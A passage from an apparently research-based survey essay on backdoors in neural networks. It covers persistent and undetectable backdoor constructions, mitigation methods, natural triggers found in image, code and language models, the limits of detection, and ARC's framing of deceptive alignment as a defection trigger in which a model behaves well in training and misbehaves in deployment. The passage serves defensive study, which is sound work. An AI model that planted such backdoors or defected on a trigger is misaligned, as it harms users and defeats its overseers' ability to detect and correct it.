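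Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that any network can be rewritten as one that computes the same function and is persistent, meaning that the gradient of the error is zero for every weight. Snoogle places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing a weight in one copy can alter only that copy's vote, and the other two still form a majority. The final unit also tolerates small changes. It adds up three votes of 0 or 1 and compares the total with 3/2, but since the copies always agree, the total is always 0 or 3, and any threshold in between gives the same answer. Gradient descent therefore leaves the network unchanged, whatever measure of error the bank uses and however long it trains.

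This is less alarming than it sounds, because the proof uses units that output only 0 or 1. Practical networks use units whose output changes gradually, so that gradient descent has gradients to follow. A bank that read the weights would also see three identical copies, and a network that never changes during fine-tuning is itself suspicious. The theorem rules out a general guarantee that fine-tuning removes backdoors, but the surviving signature checker is the more practical worry.

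Deleting parts of the network has a similar limit. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, explains that pruning individual units fails against a backdoor built into the network's wiring, because the wiring stays intact. Some newer methods cut more precisely but require prior knowledge of what to remove. For example, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors from language models but assumes that somebody has already identified the trigger.

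Applying a defence to a model with no backdoor can reduce its performance. *TARE* (2026) compares the performance that a poisoned model loses under a defence with the loss in a matching clean model. In its analysis of results from BackdoorBench, a standard collection of tests, the clean model lost about 2 points. The loss attributable to removing the backdoor was 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

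### A definition that starts from the true labels

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* aims for a guarantee that covers every backdoor, including those that no efficient test can detect. It defines a mitigator as an efficient algorithm that can query the supplied network f and draw correctly labelled examples from the bank's data distribution D, but never reads the network's weights. A global mitigator returns a complete new network. A local mitigator takes one input x*, which the attacker may have chosen, and returns only the answer for that input.

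To count as secure, a mitigator must produce practically the same result whichever network it started from. For each D there has to be an ideal distribution of clean models, fixed without reference to f. For every f whose error is at most ε₀, two conditions must hold:

1. The mitigator's output is distributed almost exactly like a draw from the ideal distribution.
2. The output's error is at most ε₁, except with negligible probability.

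Alam and Saalmann express the first condition using a simulator, an imaginary program that is given D but not f. If the simulator's answers are statistically close to the mitigator's on every input, Snoogle's choices have left no usable trace in the mitigator's answers.

The mitigator must also use far fewer resources than training a new model would. Otherwise the bank could satisfy the definition by discarding f and training a replacement.

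The 2022 definition compares Snoogle's network with what an honest trainer would have delivered. The constructions below instead take the true labelling, or an estimate of it from fresh data, as their ideal. Their guarantee covers every network that is accurate enough, whether Snoogle planted its errors or an honest trainer made them by accident. The bank can check the accuracy itself with labelled examples, but it has to assume that the true labels have a simple enough structure and that Snoogle has no control over them.

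These roles are nearly the reverse of those in the game of Christiano and colleagues, where the attacker picks the distribution and the trigger is drawn at random. Here the distribution comes from nature and the attacker may pick the input. The guarantee therefore covers the doctored applications that Snoogle sells, whereas a theorem about random triggers does not.

### Recovering an answer from other answers

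The method comes from work in the 1980s and early 1990s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to some sums, scattered at random, and you need x + y. You pick a random number r, ask for (x + r) + (y − r), and repeat with new values of r. Most of the answers will be right, so the most common one is almost certainly x + y, even if the calculator always gets the original sum wrong.

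For a linear example, suppose Snoogle sells the bank a model that gives each application a numerical score, and the true score is very nearly a weighted sum of the entries. An application x* arrives. Its true score is 0.30, but Snoogle has made the model answer 0.95. The local mitigator never uses that answer. It draws a random application x and then a second one, x′, on the straight line that runs from x* through x. Suppose x is at distance 0.9 from x* and scores 0.75, while x′ is at distance 0.8 and scores 0.70. A weighted sum changes at a constant rate along any straight line, here by 0.05 over a distance of 0.1, so the mitigator can follow the line back to x*:

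0.75 − 0.9 × (0.05 / 0.1) = 0.30

Snoogle may have corrupted the answer at x or x′ too, so the mitigator repeats the calculation with many random pairs and takes the median. The theorem holds if up to 1% of the model's answers are arbitrarily wrong. With 6,400 pairs, which take at most 12,800 queries, the chance that the final answer's error exceeds the bound is below one in 100 million. The number of queries does not depend on how many entries an application has.

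x′ must be chosen so that each of the two points, considered alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. Otherwise, the model's overall accuracy is no guide to its answers there. If x* is the centre of a ball in n dimensions, picking x′ evenly along the line would put it in the inner half of the radius 50% of the time. But that region contains only 1/2ⁿ of the ball's volume, so Snoogle could corrupt the model's answers throughout it without any visible loss of accuracy. The mitigator therefore picks a distance r with probability proportional to rⁿ⁻¹, which matches how volume grows with distance.

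This is also why the method resists the attack that defeats noisy copies. The copies all lie near x*, so Snoogle can spoil them by corrupting only the inputs in that region. To spoil most of the random pairs, Snoogle would have to corrupt a noticeable share of all inputs, and the bank would detect that in its accuracy test.

The method requires a very accurate model because it amplifies the model's errors. In the example, if the model's answers at x and x′ are off by 0.001 in opposite directions, the estimate for x* is off by 0.017. In high dimensions, almost all points lie close to the far end of the line, so x and x′ are close together and the error grows roughly in proportion to n. For an application with 100 entries and a final error of at most 0.1, the theorem requires the supplied model to be within 0.00005 of the truth on 99% of inputs.

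### Polynomials and parities

If the true score is a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator queries d + 1 points on the line and fits a curve through them. This loses far more precision. With 100 entries and degree 2, the theorem requires the supplied model to be about four billion times as precise as the final answer.

The global mitigator handles yes/no questions about inputs made of n values, each +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity multiplies together the values in some chosen set of positions. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every weight is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. Fourier-heavy functions include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few positions.

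Suppose τ is 0.3 and the supplied network's mean squared error is at most 0.0025. Each of its weights then differs from the true one by at most 0.1, so parities that belong to the true function have a weight of at least 0.2, and all others have a weight of at most 0.1. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm, devised for cryptography, can list the parities with large weights by querying the network. Snoogle cannot change this list without making the network too inaccurate to pass the bank's test. The mitigator then discards the network's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labelled examples. It uses nothing from Snoogle except the list, so the result is secure even against an observer with unlimited computing power.

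In the table, s is the security parameter, δ is the error the bank will accept in the final answer, and "benign noise" means random errors in the true labels that no attacker controls.

| True labels close to | What the bank gets | Labelled examples | Queries | How accurate the supplied model must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Fourier-heavy function | A new model | Polynomial in 1/τ | Polynomial in n and 1/τ | Mean squared error at most (τ/6)² |
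| A linear function | One answer | None | Proportional to s | Within δ/(20n) on 99% of inputs |
| A linear function with benign noise | One answer, with no systematic bias | About √n · ln n | Twice as many | Within about δ/n^0.9 on 90% of inputs, for large n |
| A polynomial of degree d | One answer | None | s(d + 1) | Within δ/(4(80nd²)ᵈ) on all but a share 1/(20d) of inputs |

The examples in the table don't include those the bank needs to test the model's accuracy beforehand.

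### When repairing is easier than detecting

A local mitigator can also show where a network is wrong. If the corrected score for an application is 0.30 and the network gives 0.95, the bank knows the network is wrong about this application, but not whether anyone planted the error. This raises the question of whether a defender can ever repair answers without being able to detect the bad inputs.

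Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, study this question for adversarial examples. Their trainer is honest, so the results do not apply directly to Snoogle's networks. The game has three rounds:

1. The trainer uses K labelled samples to train a model f, gives it to the attacker, and may keep some information private.
2. The attacker, who may draw far fewer samples than the trainer, sends back an input.
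3. The defender responds. In the detection version, the defender only decides whether to flag the input. In the mitigation version, the defender also gives an answer of their own.

Detection succeeds if f is right on every input that the defender lets through. Mitigation succeeds if the defender's own answer is right on every such input. In both versions, the defender may flag ordinary inputs only rarely. (The formal definitions use batches of inputs and allow a small error rate.)

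For classification, repairing a model's answers and detecting bad inputs are equivalent. A defender who can repair answers can flag any input on which the repaired answer differs from f's, and one who can detect bad inputs can repeat f's answer on the rest. Flagging differences works only if each input has a single right answer. When a model writes text, two good answers to the same request will usually differ, so a difference is not evidence of an error.

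Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task with many valid answers in which a backdoor can be neutralised but not detected. Every training sample contains a digital signature on the same message, so someone with more samples holds more distinct signatures. A question at level k comes with a proof that somebody holds k signatures, and a valid answer must prove possession of at least k + √k signatures. A model trained on K samples can therefore answer questions up to roughly level K.

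The attacker starts with an easy question and feeds each answer back to f as the next question. With K equal to a million, about 2,000 rounds lead to a question that f cannot answer, which the attacker then encrypts. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted too, so no efficient detector can recognise this one. But with on the order of √K fresh samples, here a few thousand at most, a defender can answer questions slightly beyond f's limit, including this one, without decrypting it.

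The proof assumes three cryptographic tools:

- Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and lets the attacker check that f really fails on the encrypted question.
- Publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs are short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal nothing about the signatures behind them.
- Strongly unforgeable signatures, which the signature backdoor also uses, ensure that the only way to get more signatures is to draw more samples.

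These assumptions are much stronger than the one-way functions behind the signature backdoor, and the task was built for the proof. The defender wins by keeping a slightly better model that the attacker has never seen. Gluch and Goldwasser acknowledge that the trainer could draw the extra samples during training and keep them private. A bank that buys its only model from Snoogle has no such second model, so it would need its own data and the ability to improve the one it bought.

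### The distance to networks in use

Averaging over noisy copies is the only method here that has a guarantee and that a bank could use on an ordinary deep network today. It needs no special structure in the network, and the bank can measure how much it reduces performance. But the bank has to know roughly how large Snoogle's changes are, and the guarantee covers only the stability of the answers, which may still be wrong.

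The corrections in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* are far from current practice. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region, which is true of neither loan applications nor photographs. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Feldman proved in 2009 that a learner that must work for every possible distribution gains essentially nothing from querying the labelling function. A mitigator that worked for all distributions would therefore be no more efficient than training from scratch, even if the network it queried were perfect.

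The accuracy requirements are also strict. If a form has 1,024 yes/no questions and the true rule is a decision tree of depth 10, the general bound for such trees gives a τ of about 0.002. The global mitigator then requires a classifier that errs on at most one application in 38 million. Few real classifiers are nearly that accurate, and checking that one is would take tens of millions of labelled applications.

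In the linear case, correcting the model saves the bank little work. If the true score of a 100-entry application is as nearly linear as the theorem requires, a few hundred labelled applications should be enough for the bank to estimate the weights itself, so it would have little need for Snoogle or a neural network. People train deep networks for tasks whose true labelling nobody can describe so simply, and no comparable correction is known for those tasks.

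Alam and Saalmann list the questions still open in April 2026, including which mathematical structure makes mitigation possible and whether noisy copies and global correction can be combined. They also ask whether natural language has a useful form of the property that makes the calculator trick work. For the bank's chatbot, this would mean turning a customer's question into several random questions, each of which looks ordinary on its own, and then working out the right reply from their answers.

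## What do the definitions say about triggers that nobody planted?

A mitigator that works from the true labels corrects both planted and accidental errors. The 2022 definition of a backdoor does not by itself distinguish between them, though readers might expect it to, since a backdoor is something that a person put there. Researchers have found many triggers in networks that nobody tampered with.

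### Honest training can meet the definition

The difficulty arises in the earlier case, where Backdoor runs Train unchanged and Activate is a standard search for adversarial examples. Snoogle follows its contract in every detail, yet it still has a white-box undetectable backdoor. This is an inference from the definitions and does not appear in the 2022 paper. It relies on Remark 4.3, in which Goldwasser and colleagues allow the backdoor key to contain the model.

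The activation condition, if read strictly, is hard for a search to meet. S is a fixed set of inputs, and Activate must succeed on every input in S, whichever network the random draws produce. A search that works on 95% of inputs but fails on a different 5% in each network satisfies only a relaxed condition that allows exceptions.

Some honest networks come very close to the strict version too. Take a network of random Fourier features whose inputs have more coordinates than the network has units. Adding a vector v to an input reverses every feature if

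⟨gᵢ, v⟩ = 1/2, for every unit i

These are m linear equations in d unknowns, where m is the number of units and d the number of coordinates, so anyone who can read the weights can find a solution. With a million coordinates and 10,000 units, the shortest solution has a length of about ½√(m/d), or 0.05. Adding it to any application reverses the decision, unless the score is exactly zero. Nobody planted v, and practically every honestly drawn layer of this shape has such a vector.

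### How the 2022 paper separates the two

Goldwasser and colleagues contrast their backdoors with natural adversarial examples in four ways.

The paper points out that a backdoor can exist even when Train guarantees networks without adversarial examples. Searching an honestly trained network for a trigger would then find nothing, so Backdoor has to deviate from Train, and the definition does single out planted triggers. It also follows that if the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient test can certify networks as free of adversarial examples, because such a test would pass Train's networks and fail Snoogle's, and so distinguish between them. But the reply covers only training algorithms with this guarantee, which the paper calls idealised.

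Another difference is that only the key holder can use a planted backdoor. Definition 4.1 does not require this secrecy, although it is probably what most people have in mind when they hear "backdoor".

Even if Snoogle proves that it ran the agreed training procedure, the model can still contain a planted backdoor. It can also contain natural triggers, because honest training produces them.

The remaining difference is size, which is about d^ε for a planted backdoor and √d for natural adversarial examples. For a million coordinates and ε = 1/3, these are 100 and 1,000. The √d figure comes from Talagrand's inequality, which Vaikuntanathan and colleagues use, but the inequality gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, so the actual distance may be much smaller. In an extreme case, a classifier answers according to whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, and flipping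 any single bit changes the answer. One therefore has to measure how small natural triggers are in a particular network.

### When outsiders do better than the key holder

Someone without the key to the random-feature backdoor can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation that Bogdanov and colleagues credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The backdoor's owner therefore lacks the exclusive power that the contrast with natural examples suggests.

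The vector v shows one way this can happen. In the earlier example, Snoogle's key has a length of 20 and can fail near the decision boundary. The outsider's v is 400 times shorter and reverses every feature exactly, so it works near the boundary too. The key is still better in that it changes only 100 coordinates, whereas v changes nearly all of them by around 0.00005 each. If the application form rounds its entries more coarsely than that, v is useless. When there are more units than coordinates, the equations generally have no solution, but an outsider who wants to reverse one decision only has to change the sign of one weighted sum.

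Bogdanov and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a strength above 1, which means the key holder must do better than any efficient outsider. This also excludes the case where Backdoor is identical to Train, since any outsider with the model can run the same search.

A trainer may also have records that outsiders lack, such as the random draws used in training. In the earlier toy case, the honest algorithm Checked created a signing key and then erased it. Someone who ran Checked but forgot to erase the key would deliver an honest network and still have exclusive power over it. So a condition on strength measures an insider's advantage, which usually comes from tampering but can also come from records kept after honest training.

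The condition also compares Snoogle's key with what outsiders can do. Suppose anyone who has the bank's embedding model can find two unrelated applications whose embeddings lie within 0.01 of each other. If Snoogle's key achieves 0.001, the strength is below 10. If the key achieves 0.01, the strength is below 1 and Snoogle has no meaningful backdoor, although anyone with the model can fool the bank. Making the honest network harder to fool would raise the strength of the same key. So a high strength shows that Snoogle has an unfair advantage, but a low strength does not show that the network is safe. The definition also does not count the natural keys of an honest matrix as a fault, since nobody can find them.

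### Searching ordinary networks for triggers

In 2022 *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reported a search of 56 ordinary networks from the internet, most of them image classifiers, for natural counterparts of 20 published backdoor attacks. The search found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every network. Scanners built for planted backdoors found at most 65.

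A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels made one standard image classifier assign 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single wrong class. In a model that classifies film reviews, the single word "tomatoes" could reverse the output on 90% of the test samples.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and the square root of that is 224. The natural patch covers about 480 pixels, roughly twice that square root, but it has to work on nearly all images, which is harder than finding a separate change for each. The planted patch in the same comparison covers about 2,300 pixels. Small triggers are thus a feature of the cryptographic constructions, and backdoors planted by doctoring the training data can need larger changes than natural triggers do.

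People who had the weights found all of these triggers by deliberately searching for them, so the count shows that triggers exist but not how often anyone would find one by accident. Retraining could also remove the kinds of trigger studied, while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### A planted pattern can be an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that when an attacker doctors training examples, nobody can tell the planted trigger from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they added a hat to a picture of something else. A photo collection that happened to contain many cats in hats could have the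 same effect.

Some triggers also work without any doctored training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the original ImageNet label it "tennis ball". Earlier work found that antlers have the same effect for "deer" in CIFAR-10.

Khaddaj and colleagues use "indistinguishable" more loosely than cryptographers do, without comparing two distributions or bounding a distinguisher's advantage. They argue that because nobody has a formal description of how natural images are distributed, a defender with one dataset has no standard for how many of its cats should be wearing hats. A defender who could draw fresh honest data could compare how often cats wear hats in the two sets. The 2022 definition covers detectors that are specialised for the data distribution, so the two results concern different defenders.

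Existing defences avoid the problem by making assumptions about the attack, each of which can fail. Some assume that the network represents doctored examples differently from clean ones, but an attacker who knows this can make the representations similar. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. (Their measure of strength is unrelated to backdoor strength.) Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature when exactly k other examples with that feature are in its training set. The strength of the feature is

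g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training data helps a classifier recognise that breed a great deal, whereas adding one more picture with grass in it changes little. Researchers planted a small red square in 1% of CIFAR-10 and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data to estimate this effect for the square.

Their defence removes the training examples that contain the strongest feature. If a natural feature were stronger than the planted one, the defence would remove the examples with the natural feature instead. They accept this because the natural feature would then be the more effective trigger, so there would be no reason to target the planted one first. They call the distinction between natural and planted features "largely artificial" unless further assumptions are made.

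### Newer measurements on language models

*Securing Code Understanding* extends the search to models that read and write program code. It searches for variable or function names that change a model's output, in 44 combinations of model, task and target. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which the best name found had the intended effect, for three models fine-tuned on clean data for the study.

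| Task | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether code is defective, one direction | 18.1 | 2.8 | 62.3 |
| The same task, other direction | 57.2 | 9.9 | 73.8 |
| Summarising code, four word swaps | 1.3–9.9 | 7.1–22.4 | 1.0–5.2 |
| Repairing code, four symbol swaps | 2.2–9.1 | 1.2–6.0 | 1.2–3.9 |

Planted triggers worked on close to 100% of inputs in the defect task. A natural trigger is supposed to work on any input, but many have such low success rates that calling them triggers overstates what they do. On summaries, the average rate was 5.4% for StarCoder and 7.1% for DeepSeek-Coder. The study calls these models large, but they have only about a billion parameters, so we can infer little from this result about the largest models of 2026.

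Some of the triggers are words programmers use every day. In one search for code that reads credentials from a file, renaming a variable from "path" to "filename" moved an insecure snippet from sixth place to second. "Filename" occurs in 3.66% of the Python samples. An undetectable backdoor could not use such a common trigger to cause extra errors, but a natural trigger can be this common because Train's error rate already includes the mistakes the trigger causes.

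The study attributes natural triggers to biased datasets and finds that the training procedure makes little difference, while the 2022 study suggested that procedure and architecture also contributed. If the data are the main cause, honest retraining on the same data will tend to reproduce the trigger, so a comparison with honest training will treat it as normal. The triggers also carried over between models fine-tuned on the same dataset. An attacker could therefore find triggers in their own model and use them against another without seeing its weights.

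IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, met the same problem in TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 to detect planted backdoors. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) write that models often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as associating cows with grass. The detection method that arguably did best in the programme's competitions was trigger inversion, which searches for an input change that sets off the suspected behaviour. This search can also find natural triggers, and finding a trigger does not by itself show where it came from. Reese and colleagues see this as a benefit, because some of the programme's methods can also help find safety flaws that no attacker caused.

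*Patronus* (2025) reports that its trigger search raised no false alarms on 15 clean language models, although a sample of 15 is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%. On backdoored models, the same search also flagged words that the attackers had never chosen. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers in backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These extra triggers are hard to classify because nobody planted them individually, but they may be side effects of the planting.

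In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe experiments with a few hundred backdoored models, including versions of six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In one test they tried 12,000 random items from each model's vocabulary, along with a list of likely triggers. For most models the planted trigger was among the most effective, but many other items also got the model to answer harmful requests. In Qwen3-4B the planted trigger ranked only in the middle. An automated search for effective prompt endings never found the planted trigger, but it did find generic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals. A method that also used the curvature of the model's response recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time.

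These backdoors would not meet the 2022 definition. Hughes and colleagues report that the backdoored models were significantly easier to jailbreak by ordinary means, so a detector could tell them apart from honestly fine-tuned models by comparing jailbreak rates. They acknowledge in the post that the planting was crude.

It also gives the example of a language model that answers in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:". This short phrase reliably changes the model's behaviour on any text that follows, much as a backdoor trigger does, but nobody minds. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a defender has to know which behaviour the attacker wants, because a search for arbitrary triggers would mostly find harmless ones. A trigger sets off *unwanted* behaviour, and a defender can't tell from the weights what the bank wants.

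### When training itself hides the condition

ARC also studied backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to get the opportunity to behave uncooperatively later. The bank's chatbot, for example, might follow policy as long as a conversation could be part of its training, and stop when it sees a clear sign of real use. ARC calls such a sign a defection trigger.

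In ARC's analogy, the original function f is a system that behaves well everywhere, the backdoored function f* is the deceptive system, and x* is the trigger for its defection. The attacker is the training process, so no person plants anything or holds a key.

If Train itself tends to produce deceptive systems, comparison with honest training is of no use, because a deceptive system is a typical sample from the reference process. This is the most serious case of the earlier argument that Backdoor can equal Train.

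The game in which a defender judges incoming inputs looks more promising at first, because its reference is the function f rather than a training algorithm. The defender can win if f and f* differ on a fraction of inputs that is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. ARC argues that this is a reasonable assumption for deceptive alignment. If the two functions differed more often, the training data would contain many inputs on which the deceptive system misbehaved, and training would correct it. The argument depends on training data growing in proportion to the number of parameters.

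ARC nevertheless doubts that its defences would work against triggers that nobody planted. The theorem assumes that the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f, but training need not meet that condition. A defection trigger depends on the system's own reasoning about its situation. The example in which an attacker removes an existing exception from f shows how much the defender loses when f can depend on the trigger.

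Another weakness of the voting defence is that it learns new models from scratch, so whatever made the first system deceptive could make the new ones deceptive too. ARC concedes that the defence appears to be "exploiting the flaw in our analogy". Methods that look for a more "normal" function near the suspect one might also favour deception, if strategic reasoning is a simple and general way to do well in training.

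ARC suggests several changes to the game. The attacker might have to learn f from a dataset, or work with limited computing power. The defender might see the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching a model train. In another version, the attacker may choose the trigger, provided it satisfies a formal condition that takes a lot of computation to check. That version would model a system that waits for evidence its trainers could not easily fake.

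### Does it matter who put the trigger there?

One view is that intent and secrecy matter. A bank can look for natural triggers with the same tools an attacker would use and retrain the network when it finds one, but no efficient search will find Snoogle's signing key. The bank can also learn something about Snoogle from evidence of planting, and therefore about every other model it bought from Snoogle.

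The definitions depend on secrecy. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an honest developer could plant the same vector z as a proof of authorship. The developer would reveal z, and anyone could check with two queries that the network gives nearly the same output on z as on an input of zeros. The network and the key are the same as in the attack, and only the purpose differs.

The opposing view focuses on the harm to the victim. If the bank refuses a sound applicant because of a coincidence in old data, the applicant is harmed just as much as if someone had planted the trigger. The researchers who searched for natural triggers in 2022 concluded that these are as dangerous as planted ones because attackers can exploit both equally. Natural triggers can also go off by accident, as when a programmer names a variable "filename", whereas a cryptographic trigger practically never does.

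This second view is right for judging how much harm a network can do, but it does not give the bank a rule for choosing a network. All 56 ordinary networks in that search had a natural trigger, so a bank that rejected every network with a trigger might have nothing left to buy. The bank needs to know roughly how many triggers honest training normally produces and how bad they are, though it can still decide that the normal level is unacceptable.

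Snoogle could train a network exactly as agreed, search it for natural triggers, and sell what it finds. The bank would lose as much money as if Snoogle had planted them, but the network would be honest by any comparison with Train. If Snoogle instead trained a hundred honest networks and delivered the one with the most convenient trigger, it would have chosen the trigger without creating it. This choice would be detectable, because a detector could run any efficient test that Snoogle used to pick the network, and a trigger that appears in 1% of honest networks would appear in well over half of those that Snoogle delivers.

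## What can be shown about a single trained network?

The bank has one file of weights and wants to know whether Snoogle planted a backdoor in it. The answer depends on how the file was produced. Snoogle's algorithm Backdoor and the honest algorithm Checked can produce identical files, and when they do, the bank cannot tell from the weights which one was used. The bank can still work out how much a test result should change its opinion.

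### What a passed test is worth

Suppose the bank thinks, before any test, that there is a 2% chance of a planted backdoor. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a test result:

odds after = odds before × Pr[result | planted] / Pr[result | honest]

Suppose a scanner flags 5% of honest networks and 80% of networks that a clumsy attacker has backdoored. It then passes 95% of the honest networks and 20% of the backdoored ones, so a pass divides the odds of such a backdoor by 4.75 and lowers the bank's suspicion from 2% to about 0.4%. A flag multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the suspicion from 2% to about 25%.

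If Snoogle uses an undetectable scheme, the scanner flags 5% of the planted networks, plus or minus a negligible amount, because a larger difference from the rate for honest networks would make it a successful distinguisher. Each result is as likely for a planted network as for an honest one, so the suspicion stays at 2% whether the network passes or is flagged. Using more scanners doesn't help, since running a hundred efficient tests in a row is itself an efficient test.

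In practice the bank does not know which kind of attacker it faces. If it splits its 2% suspicion evenly between the two, a clean scan lowers the total to about 1.2%, and more than four fifths of that is suspicion of an undetectable backdoor. Better scanners could eliminate the half assigned to clumsy attackers, but the total would never fall below about 1%, because a clean scan is evidence only against attackers the scan can catch.

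The weights may contain more information than the bank can extract. With the random-feature backdoor, someone with unlimited time could find the hidden layers and be almost certain that Snoogle had planted them. The 2% is a reasonable estimate for a bank with limited computing power.

### When the two distributions are close

Computing power matters much less for the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, where the tampered and honest distributions nearly coincide. Suppose their total variation distance is 0.1 and a fair coin decides which kind of network the bank gets. The chance that a test guesses correctly is

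½ · Pr[flag | planted] + ½ · (1 − Pr[flag | honest]) = ½ + ½ · (difference between the two rates)

The difference is at most 0.1, so the best possible guess is right at most 55% of the time. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same bound to the distance between clean and poisoned training sets.

This limits a test's average success, but a single result can still be conclusive. For example, a test that flags 10% of planted networks and no honest ones has an advantage of only 0.1, yet a flag would prove tampering. A pass would lower the bank's estimate of the chance of tampering from 2% to 1.8%. If the distance were negligible, such conclusive flags would have negligible probability.

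### Where the numbers come from

The calculation for the undetectable scheme used "5% plus or minus a negligible amount", which doesn't give a number for a network of one fixed size. Only a concrete bound would, because an asymptotic theorem could hold even if some test caught every planted network of the size the bank bought.

The 5% false-alarm rate may be unavailable too. Measuring it requires running the scanner on honest networks of the right kind, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that pretrained models have no canonical distribution of clean weights. If the scanner catches 80% of clumsy backdoors and raises false alarms on 1% of honest networks, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 62%. If the false-alarm rate is 40%, a flag raises that probability only to about 4%. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all published defences report results only for backdoored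 models, so a buyer often cannot do this calculation.

### Can one detector work against every attack?

The 80% also depends on the attack. Pichler and colleagues ask whether a detector could work without any information about the attack. In their setting, the attacker poisons only the training data. With some fixed probability, each example is replaced by one from another distribution, and training then proceeds normally. The detector gets the trained network and some extra clean examples, and must determine whether the attack took place.

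Their main result holds even for a much better informed detector, one that sees the whole training set and knows the clean distribution exactly. It also requires the attacker's examples to be very unlike clean ones, at a total variation distance of at least 1 − β for some small β. If infinitely many different examples are possible, then for every detector there is a clean distribution and an attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. If only |X| examples are possible and |X| is large, an error rate of α requires a training set of at least about

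N ≥ √(β|X| · ln(1/(2α)))

A simple case shows where such a square root can come from. Suppose there are a trillion possible loan records, all equally likely. The attacker secretly picks a random thousandth of them and draws every false example from that set. The two distributions are 0.999 apart, but each false record looks ordinary on its own, and the detector isn't given the set. The only clue is that false records repeat sooner, because they come from a billion possibilities instead of a trillion. With an error rate of 10%, the formula gives a minimum of 40,000 training records.

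Pichler and colleagues evaluate the bound for real datasets, again with a 10% error rate and β = 0.001. Iris, a small table of flower measurements, needs only tens of examples. Adult, a table of census records and the most like a loan form of these datasets, needs at least 10⁹, and CIFAR-10 needs at least 10³⁶⁹⁷.

These figures are limited evidence of a practical problem. The theorem concerns the worst data distribution and attack for a given detector, whereas a bank knows roughly what its applications look like. The definition also doesn't require the false examples to install a trigger. In the trillion-record case, every false example is a record that could have occurred honestly, and training on them might do no harm.

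Pichler and colleagues give a toy example in which the attack is harmful. The detector measures one combination of each example's features and label. In a set of 150 examples, the attacker replaces examples at a rate of one half, shifting the features and reversing the labels so that this combination keeps its usual distribution. This moves the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector finds nothing unusual.

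Despite this result, a detector can succeed when the number of possible examples is small enough for the training set to cover them well. It can also succeed when no false example could also be a clean one, because a single impossible record then reveals the attack. This helps someone who has the training data, but not necessarily a bank that has only the weights. A detector that knows the attacker's distribution has to choose between two known alternatives, so its success depends only on how much they differ. Pichler and colleagues call the search for a universal detector "an exercise in futility" and conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attack or the data.

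### Presence has a proof, absence does not

Suppose a Snoogle employee tells the bank that its network contains the signature backdoor. The bank can pick an application at random and ask the employee for a doctored version. If the doctored version carries a valid signature and the network reverses its decision, the bank can confirm the claim without statistics. Anyone without the signing key would have only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature, so somebody must have generated that key and kept it.

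Bogdanov and colleagues use the same reasoning to propose a proof of authorship. No efficient outsider can find a vector that works like the planted z, so the developer can prove authorship by revealing z. But this works only once, because anyone who has seen z can also claim the model or use z to fool it. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which they expect to be practical because the check is so simple. It would convince the public that the developer knows a suitable z without disclosing it, and the developer could repeat it many times without helping anyone else make such a proof.

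Either demonstration shows that someone holds a secret they could not have worked out from the weights, but only if it is hard for outsiders to find a working key. In a network of random Fourier features with more input coordinates than units, anyone can compute a vector that reverses every decision, so producing one is not evidence that Snoogle planted anything. Neither demonstration shows who created the secret, since anyone who stole z would also pass.

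There is no comparable way to show that a network has no backdoor. A failed search rules out only the keys it tried. Undetectability rules out any test of the weights that usually passes honest networks and usually fails those with planted backdoors, since such a test would be a distinguisher. Snoogle can't easily prove its innocence either, because an honest firm that ran Checked and erased the signing key has no way to show that it kept no copy.

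However, Snoogle knows how it made the network. The theorems about undetectability apply only to tests of the finished weights, so they do not rule out a certificate that draws on the training record.

### Why the random numbers need a certificate too

A proof of training convinces the bank that a network is the output of an agreed algorithm on agreed data. Snoogle first publishes a commitment to the data, a short fingerprint that prevents Snoogle from changing the data later. It then proves that each update followed the algorithm. A zero-knowledge version of the proof keeps the data and weights private.

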